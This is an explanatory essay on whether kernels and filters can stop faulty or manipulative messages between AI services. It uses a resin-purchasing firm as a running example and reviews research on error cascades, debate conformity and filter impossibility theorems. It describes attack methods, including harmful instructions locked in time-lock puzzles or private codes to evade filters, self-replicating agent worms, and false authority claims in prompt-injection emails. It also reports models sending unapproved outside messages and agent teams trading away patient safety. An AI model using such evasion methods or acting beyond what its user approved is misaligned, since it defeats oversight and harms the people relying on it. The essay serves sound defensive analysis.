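The Buyer could avoid harm by never acting on the approval sentence, but then finance's genuine approval on Monday would have no effect. To be both safe and useful, the Buyer must place the order on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, although it receives the same words on both days. If it has no other evidence and places the order with probability p, it errs on Tuesday with probability p and on Monday with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, so reading the words more skilfully can't reduce their sum. The Buyer can do better only by getting evidence from elsewhere, such as finance's own records.

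In the misleading truth example, every sentence the supplier wrote would pass a fact-check. The harm appears only when the firm buys resin that burns at the thickness of its plugs, so a useful specification has to cover outcomes as well as individual statements. Someone also has to decide what the supplier should have disclosed. Otherwise there is no fault-free message to compare with the real one.

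The specification also has to define how long a message's effects count. The false opening date does no harm when the Analyst first reads it, but the Reader might save it in the shared memory store. If the firm later decides to accept only suppliers with 25 years in business, the saved date will lead it to accept a company that is 21 years old. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, calls this kind of dormant damage to a system's state a latent error. If the specification counts effects for only a short period, it will miss errors like this one.

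The specification may also be wrong. Rushby explains that, to safety engineers, a system can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its designers specified the wrong service. He notes that the accident researchers Leveson and Perrow both attribute most accidents to poor foresight and inadequate requirements. The A330 accident supports this view. According to the ATSB, the nose-down commands were consistent with the control system's designed logic. The accident also fell within the certification limits, which allowed an effect of that severity up to once in 10 million flight hours, because it was the only known case in more than 28 million.

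Safety engineers try to avoid the problem by starting from the consequences they want to prevent and working back to hazards, which are conditions that can lead to those consequences and that the system can control. Rushby's example is air traffic control, which cannot make pilots alert or skilful but can try to keep aircraft from coming within, say, two miles of each other horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

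The resin buyer's firm could do something similar. It wants to prevent fires and fraud. Its AI services can't control how customers use a plug, but they do control whether the firm orders resin without a test certificate for the right thickness, or pays without a matching approval in finance's records. These conditions are much narrower than "harm", and ordinary software could check at least some of them, but they don't cover dangers that nobody at the firm thought of.

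None of the three definitions rules out fault D. In this fault, the services share an outdated belief about the fire standard, but none of them has influenced another, so the firm can buy the wrong resin even if a guarantee of no influence holds. If the people who wrote the specification also hold this belief, they will consider the purchase a success.

### How semantic isolation differs from related aims

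Confidentiality concerns who can learn something, whereas semantic isolation concerns what a message can cause its receiver to do. The Reader could reveal the firm's maximum price to a supplier without writing anything false, while Fault B reveals no secret. Rules that protect secrets can also help false information spread. Rushby describes the Bell–La Padula model, an early set of such rules, under which a program may read data only at or below its own level of secrecy and write only at or above it. A program that handles public emails may therefore write into the most secret files. This leaks nothing, but it gives a supplier's false claim a path to the services that the firm guards most closely.

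A covert channel carries information by an indirect route, such as the timing of a shared cache. Faults B and C travel openly through permitted channels, so closing every covert channel would not affect them. The two problems overlap if services hide forbidden messages in the wording of text they are permitted to send. The firm would then have to restrict what the services can write as well as the hardware they share.

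Content moderation sorts material into categories such as threats or instructions for making weapons. "$4.00 per kilogram" fits none of them. It is a fault only because the supplier offered a different price, and the damage depends on what the Analyst does with it. An abusive email that quotes the right price might fail moderation but would not harm the purchase.

Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. An Analyst that tried to save the firm money would still recommend the wrong supplier if the Reader gave it the wrong price. Conversely, a Reader that was trying to defraud the firm could not make a Buyer place an unapproved order if the Buyer accepted approvals only from finance's own records.

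## How semantic faults spread between AI services

An error in one AI service's message can shrink or grow as other services read the message and write their own. Both have happened in experiments from 2025 and 2026, where the services are mostly called agents. In most of these experiments, each agent had its own context window and saw the others' work only as text, so errors could spread only through permitted channels.

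### Three models revise one answer

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors shrank, at least by one measure, when two or three language models answered the same question in turn. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and the questions covered ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers ran 500 of these chains, half with two models and half with three.

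They split every answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and had a language model judge them. This gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a hallucination is a plausible statement that the facts don't support. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, the agreement between an answer's claims and the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

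An answer can lose unsupported claims and correct ones at the same time. Suppose a summary of a supplier's offer contains eight correct details and two invented ones. A second service deletes both inventions, but it also drops the delivery date and changes "at least 500 kilograms" to "bulk orders". The new summary contains nothing false, yet it matches the offer on fewer points. Jamshidi and colleagues saw something similar when they followed claims from one model to the next. The second model corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, and made 7.3% worse. It also distorted or needlessly removed a further 3.8% that had been right.

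The main runs can't show how much of the improvement came from revision. The models' average scores imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went last in chains of three, so comparing first and last answers also means comparing two models. A further test of all six orders helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 when it answered last, with almost the same accuracy, so reading earlier answers probably helped. But chains that ended with LLaMA scored about 0.27, so much of the reported fall in scores seems to depend on which model answered last.

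Every model in these chains could also refer back to the original question. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that information becomes distorted in chains where each output becomes the next input. Less random word choice and tighter instructions reduced the distortion but didn't prevent it.

The resin buyer's services are closer to the children's game, because the Analyst sees the Reader's summary but not the supplier's email. Even the original question would not help the Analyst much with fault B, the mistaken unit. A model can use its training to correct a claim about photosynthesis, but this morning's resin price is too recent to be in its training data, so the Analyst would need the email to notice the mistake.

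### How the layout of a team spreads an error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, got a much worse result when they tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the agent that started the work, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, including in teams that had a reviewer.

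The notice was in an agent's standing instructions, which models generally treat as authoritative, so this experiment can't show how often an agent's own mistake would spread as far. But once the first agent had adopted the error, the others rarely stopped it.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. Two of the frameworks use a star layout, in which a central agent exchanges messages with several workers. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole team. When the researchers planted it in a worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because a worker's error can reach the other workers only through the central agent. The resin buyer's firm has no central agent, but its shared memory store could spread errors in a similar way.

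Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i accepts the error in round t. Let β be the probability that a message from one agent that accepts the error persuades another, and δ the probability that an agent drops the error again. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them passes the error on.

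In the best fit for teams in which all agents read each other, an agent with one misled neighbour has a 37% chance of accepting the error in each round (β = 0.37). With three misled neighbours, the chance is 75% (1 − 0.63³). An agent that has accepted the error has only a 2.5% chance of dropping it in each round (δ = 0.025).

According to the model, a small error grows at first if β times the network's spectral radius is greater than δ. The spectral radius measures how strongly a network feeds messages back into itself. For four agents that all read each other, it is 3, so the product is 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. In a one-way chain the spectral radius is zero, but an error at the start can still travel to the end. The test therefore detects errors that build up through repetition but can miss those that are passed along. The model also treats all messages from misled agents as equally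 persuasive, which real messages are not.

### Coordinators and independent agents

A team of agents can also limit errors by having one agent check the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with several kinds of team on the same computing budget. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and layout, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tasks that range from financial analysis to software repair.

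In the independent teams, the agents did not communicate, and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In the centralized teams, a coordinator divided up the work and cross-checked the results. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers they gave.

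The difference in completed tasks was much smaller. An independent team failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and a centralized team failed about as often.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Errors from omitted context | Numerical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 15.8–25.2% | 20.9–24.1% |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| Centralized team | 46.3% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
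| Team that discusses as equals | 47.7% | 11.2% | 18.3% |

Coordinators were good at catching omissions but much worse at catching numerical errors, a category that includes unit conversion mistakes, so a coordinator might well miss Fault B. Numerical errors were most common in hybrid teams (26.4%), which had a coordinator but also let agents message each other directly.

The independent agents never read each other's work, so their results show what happens when errors go unchecked but can't show errors spreading from agent to agent. A coordinator also doesn't help with every task. Centralized teams did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but 50% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before.

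### Giving up a correct answer

In a debate between AI agents, the agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again. An agent may abandon a correct answer because the others disagree, but it may also change its answer without any outside influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately, then reconsidered those on which they had disagreed. The second round produced data for 1,040 of these disputed questions.

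When the agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers, so a study that counts every change as a response to peer pressure would overstate that pressure. Of the answers the agents kept after reconsidering alone, 29.3% changed to another agent's answer once the agent could see what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, slightly more went from wrong to right (349) than from right to wrong (295), and the other 316 went from one wrong answer to another. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions whether the agents had read each other's reasoning or had only reconsidered alone.

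An agent's accuracy depended heavily on how many of its peers were right. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers that an agent saw from four peers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when none of the peers was, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) similarly reports that agents were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. A team like this tends to reduce the effect of one member's error but reinforce an error that most members already share.

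Hao and colleagues tested a single round of debate. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran some debates for twelve rounds. They tested three small models, with three copies of the same model in each debate, and compared every debate with agents that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. After three rounds, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers for two of the models, and the gain for the third was inconclusive. But the debating agents were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that had worked alone.

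To measure how much independent judgement remained, the researchers calculated an effective number of voters,

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. If the agents err independently, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. After twelve rounds, on questions that had first divided them, the three debating agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Agents that had worked alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10. A firm that takes three matching answers after a long discussion as confirmation is therefore counting roughly one opinion three times.

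Debate can leave a team with worse answers than its members would reach alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten identical small models on hard mathematics and science questions. In the worst configurations, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and other agents' reasoning led them to abandon up to 70.0% of their initially correct answers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as having each agent revise its answer alone, and was never more accurate. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models a firm would probably use.

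Seeing its own earlier answer can help an agent resist a majority that disagrees with it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that one small model gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't. Signs of the original premise remained in the models' internal activity after they gave in, so they may have changed their statements more than their reasoning. Following the advice to give each task a fresh context may make a service easier to sway, because it can't see its earlier conclusions.

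### Injected text that passes itself on

A manipulator can write text that gets the receiving service to repeat it, so it travels further than an ordinary mistake would. *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that malicious instructions could pass from one language model to another through the messages of a multi-agent system. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a more capable attack that spread between different agent frameworks without human action. It travelled in files that agents save and later reload, so it could outlast a single session.

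The same work concludes that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, although traditional integrity rules focus more on writing. So at the resin buyer's firm, read-only access to the shared memory store would not protect the Buyer. The Buyer couldn't alter a poisoned note, but the note would still enter its context window. The researchers' demonstrations can't show how often such attacks happen in practice.

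How a false claim is presented strongly affects how far it spreads. Xie and colleagues also sent false claims to their six frameworks as ordinary messages. Bare claims rarely survived into the agent team's final product, but claims made to look like official policy did so in most runs in five of the frameworks. The sentence "finance has approved the order" in fault C makes a similar appeal to authority. Batra and colleagues found that describing another agent as having a strong track record influenced all three of their models more than calling it a professor did, and a supplier could easily make either claim.

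This makes it harder to protect the Analyst. If the firm lets it read the supplier's original email, it might notice that the Reader got the unit wrong. But any instructions hidden in the email would then reach the Analyst without even the Reader's summary in between.

### When nobody tests the whole

A team can produce a harmful result even if none of its messages contains a false statement. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to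 give up.

The teams usually gave up more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

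Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. They had another language model read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The connection was much weaker for the news recommender.

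The resin buyer's firm has divided its work in a similar way. Each service has its own task, but nobody is responsible for whether the plugs will be safe.

Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The study covered only Claude models. Its agents shared a workspace as well as exchanging messages, so it can't isolate the effect of the messages. The remedy also requires the kind of broad access that partitions normally restrict, because an agent that can change any part of a program can also damage it.

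## Can a kernel check what a message means?

Every message between partitions passes through the partitioning kernel, so the kernel seems a natural place to stop faults that spread in messages. It already blocks messages to the wrong recipient. The resin buyer's firm might want it to block wrong prices and false approvals as well. The argument that a kernel can't guarantee this has three premises:

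1. A kernel can guarantee a rule only if it controls everything the rule mentions, and only if nothing the other software does can break the rule.
2. Whether a message is true, authorised or harmful usually depends on facts outside the kernel.
3. A checker with access to all those facts would be too complex for anyone to verify as a kernel.

Paper titles overstate most of the published theorems that seem to support a stronger conclusion, that no filter of any kind can check what a message means.

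### A kernel for traffic lights

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the small trusted kernels that protect secrets could also prevent accidents. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain "faults of commission" won't occur. A fault of commission is a wrong action, such as placing an unapproved order. A kernel that only blocks actions can't prevent faults of omission, such as never ordering any resin.

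Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restates Rushby's argument as two conditions. The kernel must control the variables in the safety rule, and no behaviour outside the kernel may be able to make the rule false. In symbols, the designers have to show that

∀α ∈ op*: P(α).

Here P is the safety rule, op* is the set of all sequences of operations inside or outside the kernel, and α is any one of those sequences. The formula means that P holds whatever operations the software performs, in any order. Noninterference also covers every sequence, but it compares two runs, whereas a rule like P applies to a single run. Proving the formula lets designers stop trusting the rest of the software, and designers of security kernels even assume that a malicious adversary wrote it.

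Traffic lights are a good test because their safety rules are short and their software is not. According to Ammann, the source code for a controller can exceed 10 megabytes, and the controller has to deal with road sensors, network messages, commands from its front panel and emergency vehicles that demand right of way. In an earlier study that he cites, most of the traffic-light programs contained hidden safety-critical faults. He designed a small kernel to go inside the controller and gave it sole control over the commands that change the lights. It enforces four rules, which he derived from an industry standard:

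- P1: In normal operation and in the automatic flashing mode, at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light.
- P2: A red light may change only after a set clearance time has passed since the lights for conflicting directions last changed.
- P3: In normal operation, a yellow light may change only after it has been yellow for a set time.
- P4: After an error, the lights must stay in a flashing mode for a set time before any software can clear the error.

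The rest of the software can request a change, but the kernel carries it out only if certain conditions are met. Before turning the northbound light green, for example, the kernel checks that every conflicting light has been red for long enough. It keeps its own record of when each light last changed, so it doesn't have to rely on the software that made the request.

As with noninterference, a proof can consider one operation at a time instead of whole sequences. It must show that the rules hold at the start and that no single operation breaks them. For each rule, Ammann identifies the few operations that could break it and shows that each first checks that it won't. For instance, only two operations can change a red light, and both wait for the clearance time. His proofs are sketches for human readers, but even these exposed a gap in the rules. The rules allowed a direction to conflict with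 itself, in which case its light could never turn green.

The kernel can stop a dangerous command even if no one has found the bug behind it. Ammann applied his rules to a published controller program with a known fault that could turn the north–south lights from green straight to red. His kernel would block that request because the lights had not turned yellow first.

He deliberately left out of the kernel the usual rule that a light stays green for a minimum time. Cutting a green light short isn't dangerous, and the controller may have to do it for an ambulance. A kernel should contain only rules that must hold without exception, because the other software can't override it.

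Ammann's kernel controls the commands sent to the traffic lights, but not the bulbs themselves. A short circuit could light two conflicting green signals while the kernel's record shows that one of them is red, so something outside the kernel has to detect the problem. Traffic lights already had a separate hardware unit that monitors the actual signals, and Ammann wanted to keep it. But this unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds everywhere. If a traffic engineer specifies 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of clearance at one intersection, for a total of 6 seconds, the hardware unit would still accept a delay of 5 seconds. The kernel would reject it because it has the local figures.

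P1 is a rule about meaning, because two green lights are dangerous only if motorists take them as permission to go. A kernel can enforce P1 without modelling how motorists interpret the lights, because engineers fixed the meaning of each colour in advance and gave the kernel sole control of the commands.

### Facts outside the kernel

The resin buyer's firm could give its kernel similar rules. The table lists five rules the firm might want and the facts each one depends on.

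| Rule | Facts it depends on | Can a kernel guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders total no more than $50,000 a month | The amounts of the orders the kernel has released | Yes |
| Only the Buyer can place orders | Which partition each request comes from | Yes |
| Finance has approved every order | A decision by people in finance | Only that a matching record exists |
| The Reader's summary gives the supplier's real price | What the supplier's email means | No |
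| The resin will not catch fire in a plug | The material, the plug and how customers use it | No |

The kernel can enforce the monthly limit because every order must pass through it. It needs only a running total and the amount of the next order. To enforce the rule about the supplier's price, it would have to find the price in an email, work out that "lb" refers to a pound of resin, and compare the result with the Reader's summary.

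Approvals fall between these two cases. Suppose finance records its approvals in a table that the kernel can read but only finance can change. The kernel could then refuse any order without a matching entry, whatever the supplier or the other services have written. This guarantees only that the entry exists. If a supplier tricks a clerk into entering an approval, the kernel will release the order, just as a short circuit can light a bulb that the kernel has recorded as off.

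The second premise is therefore true of most things that people write in messages, but designers can sometimes change this by bringing a fact under the kernel's control, as they did with the colours of traffic lights. To do this, they have to decide in advance which facts matter and then create a trustworthy record of them.

### How complex a checker would have to be

Ammann observes that a kernel has little practical advantage if it is about as complex as the software around it. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) makes the same case, based on work on an experimental device for brain surgery. Wika and Knight expected their kernel to run alongside a large amount of unreliable software, and wanted to verify the small kernel instead of that software.

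Kernels tend to grow when designers give them more to do. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that security kernels, which were supposed to perform all of a system's trusted functions, tended to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured". He proposed splitting the job into layers, with a mechanism at the bottom that only keeps programs separate.

Checking what messages mean would add far more to a kernel than the functions Rushby had in mind. A checker that compares the Reader's summaries with suppliers' emails has to understand whatever a supplier might write, and only language models come close to doing that. The developers of seL4 proved a small program correct against a precise specification, but a language model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a mathematical specification of understanding an email correctly. The checker would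 also be open to prompt injection, because it would have to read the same text as the services it protects.

The third premise is weaker for facts already recorded in a form that is easy to check. The kernel can look up an approval with a few lines of code, however long finance took to decide. A proof checker can be much smaller than the program that found the proof. The premise is an unproven engineering judgement about free text, and it leaves open whether a large, unverified filter outside the kernel could check what a message means.

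### Filters that judge programs and coded messages

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a perfect filter is impossible, however large its developers make it. They study semantic censorship, in which a filter lets a string of text through if its meaning is permissible and otherwise replaces it with a harmless string. Their first argument concerns text that describes a program, and relies on Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

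Suppose a method could always tell whether a program will place an unapproved order. Someone could take any program that places no orders and add a final step that places an unapproved one. The new program would place the order only if the original program finishes, so the method would reveal whether the original finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no method can do that in every case.

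Rice's theorem matters when AI services send each other code, but it has limits. It assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, although they cite malware detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too. The theorem also rules out only methods that are right about every program. Developers can still prove things about a particular program, as they did with seL4, and a filter can reject any program it can't analyse.

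Their second argument covers messages of limited length. The assumptions are that the sender can disguise a message with any reversible transformation, such as encryption, and that the filter has no information about which transformations the receiver can undo. A disguised message also counts as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the receiver can recover it. Under these assumptions, the filter has to permit every message or none.

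For example, suppose the firm's filter permits "The resin ships on Tuesday" and forbids "Skip the fire certificate". The Reader and the Buyer might have a private code in which the first sentence means the second. The filter can't determine from the sentence alone whether such a code exists. If it has to block everything that could encode a forbidden message, it must block the shipping sentence and, by the same reasoning, every other sentence. The general proof pairs permitted strings with forbidden ones in the same way.

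The proof requires the filter to block any message that could be forbidden. A filter that accepts some risk doesn't have to do this, and the theorem doesn't show how often such a filter would be wrong. The disguise also works only if the receiver can decode it. A Buyer with no codebook will think the shipping sentence is about shipping, so the theorem is most relevant to services that work together against their users, or to an outsider who can supply one of them with a code. Fault B (the wrong unit) and fault C (the false approval) cause harm in plain English, without a code.

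Glukhov and colleagues also show that judging each message correctly may not be enough. Each function in a piece of ransomware can be harmless on its own, and someone who knows how the functions fit together could request them in unrelated conversations. A kernel can handle simple cases, such as the Buyer splitting a $60,000 purchase into six orders, because the running total still exceeds the $50,000 limit. But nobody has a similar way to add up the harm in six paragraphs of text, and the sender may combine the parts somewhere the kernel can't observe.

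The researchers recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users. They also accept that a filter can work if it allows only messages from a list approved in advance, though this makes the model less useful.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter in a kernel would have far less computing power than the AI services around it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such a gap can make some harmful messages undetectable. They consider a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches an untrusted language model. The filter's developers can test prompts on the model, but in use, the filter lacks full access to the model's internals and must run significantly faster than the model. It must also accept ordinary innocent prompts, so it can't succeed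 by rejecting everything.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter of this kind can tell the two sources apart. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to set, but nobody can solve them without a long computation.

In the best-known version, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and publishes n with a starting number r. The solver has to square r again and again, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The answer is

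r^(2^t) mod n.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the work. The setter can take a shortcut because they know the primes.

If the primes are 7 and 11, n is 77. With r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results to get 60. Dividing 2¹⁰, which is 1,024, by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the setter needs to calculate only 2⁴, which is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, this shortcut can save an enormous amount of work.

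In the proof, a prompt contains a harmful instruction locked inside a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. The filter has too little time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but then somebody would have to verify that the filter was trustworthy. This supports the third premise, since a checker simple enough to verify may be too weak to detect what a larger model can.

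Theorem 4 concerns filters on a model's output, which are allowed to run for longer than the model. For every model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm that the second model's outputs violate. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. Neither the models nor the filter can consult the standard while they run. The researchers compare the standard to nature judging the result, as a fire would show whether the firm had bought the right resin. In the proof, though, a text violates the standard because of a message locked inside it, which is not why flammable resin is dangerous.

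The researchers acknowledge that their models are contrived. Both theorems show that some model defeats the filters, not that all models do or that ordinary ones are likely to. The proof doesn't show that a commercial language model would solve a puzzle hidden in a supplier's email. Ball and colleagues reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, once thought to be a theoretical curiosity, that attackers used to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to describe a filter as a guarantee, but filters can still be useful. A firm whose filter stops 95% of known attacks is safer than one without a filter.

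### Whether the puzzles are still hard

Theorems 1 and 4 depend on assumptions about what computers can't do quickly, and AI systems overturned at least one trusted assumption of this kind in late 2026. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simple disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a well-known logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The paper appeared one month after Anthropic and OpenAI posted the original disproofs. Ball and colleagues don't rely on this hypothesis, but its failure is a reason to check the assumptions they do rely on.

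Anyone who could quickly factor n would have the setter's shortcut, and the squaring puzzle would fail. The widely used RSA encryption system also depends on factoring being hard. Rumours spread in November 2026 that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reported on 29 November that no laboratory had published a factoring algorithm and nobody had shown a break of a real-size key. The next day, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen an important unpublished result from Anthropic. He added that it had nothing to do with RSA, according to EconoTimes' *Kobeissi Says Anthropic Cryptography Result Does Not Concern RSA* (2026).

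A large quantum computer would also break the squaring puzzle, so researchers have built other time-lock puzzles from learning with errors, a problem in the mathematics of lattices. These puzzles now look somewhat less secure than they did. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's result weakens the mathematics behind two lattice-based encryption standards. Anthropic said the method is not a practical break but had left the company "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai also said the work would not threaten today's encryption.

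Outsiders also can't assess some of the research. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported on 2 December that the US National Security Agency had called for an immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from AI companies. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings, and that nobody has "cracked" encryption as far as he knows. As of early December 2026, the assumptions behind the two theorems still stand, but are less certain than when Ball and colleagues published the theorems.

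Perfect filters would remain impossible even if all these assumptions proved false. Ball and colleagues show how to hide one instruction so that no amount of computing can recover it without a secret key, provided that the attacker and the model share the key, use it only once, and make it as long as the instruction. This version requires a model that cooperates with the attacker, so it has little bearing on an honest Buyer. But more computing power wouldn't be enough to check an honest Buyer's messages either, because breaking every code would not reveal whether finance had approved an order.

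### The same email in two situations

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on missing evidence rather than limited computing power. In one example, someone requests a travel refund by email and says the department head has approved it. As in fault C, the email contains no command, and the refund is appropriate only if the statement is true.

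One informal argument is that attackers can always supply a false claim that would justify the action they want if it were true. The claim could be about who sent a request, who authorised it, what policy applies or what the consequences would be. For example, an email might urge an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the firm could lose the account. If the agent ignores all such claims, it will sometimes ignore true ones, and if it accepts them, it will sometimes help an attacker.

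A short theorem makes part of this precise. It divides the agent's observations into verified evidence and unverified claims. Suppose two situations produce exactly the same observations, as with the Buyer's identical approvals on Monday and Tuesday, but the action is right in one and wrong in the other. The chance of wrongly acting in one and the chance of wrongly refusing in the other then add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. The proof does not rely on infinite messages, secret codes or contrived models.

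To test existing filters, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause. In one email, the clause falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the user's AI assistant to reply, while in the other it merely said, for example, that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers tested two of Meta's prompt-injection classifiers on the emails and measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email with a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

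These scores show only that two existing classifiers fail at this task. The emails in each pair have different wording, so developers could probably train a classifier to recognise claims of authority. That classifier still could not tell a false claim from a true one with the same wording, which is the case the theorem covers.

Some of the failures in these experiments were not due to missing evidence. In another test, the user asked an AI assistant only to summarise emails, so it should not have replied to any. LLaMA-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim, but also to 49.8% of the neutral ones. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. Both models had the user's request, and a better model would presumably follow it more often.

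Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better at first, replying without permission in fewer than 1% of cases. But when an automated attacker revised its emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Many of the successful emails exploited the assistant's inability to check who had really written a statement. The best of them also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

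The worst cases behind impossibility theorems are not typical. For honest errors like fault B, the typical case matters, so a filter with a low error rate may be good enough. But a manipulator looks for the worst case, and in this experiment an automated manipulator usually found it within 15 attempts.

A receiver can also look for more evidence, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that this can remove the problem. Their theorem doesn't show that every system will face two situations it can't tell apart. If a trusted source correctly tells the agent whether an action is appropriate, the agent can distinguish them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention digital proof of a sender's identity, checks against outside records and questions to the user as possible sources, but they think each method covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

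An agent's ordinary experience of working with someone can help it recognize requests that go beyond what the user delegated. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of such requests without any history, but only 7.0% when it had a record of earlier, legitimate requests to compare them with. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker who can influence the early requests might exploit this history.

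### Which promises a kernel can keep

One of these experiments involves a rule that a kernel could enforce. In an email thread, a colleague asked an assistant to do a permitted internal task, such as updating a tracker, and to write to someone outside the organisation, which the assistant's user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the last two models stopped sending them, but GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of cases.

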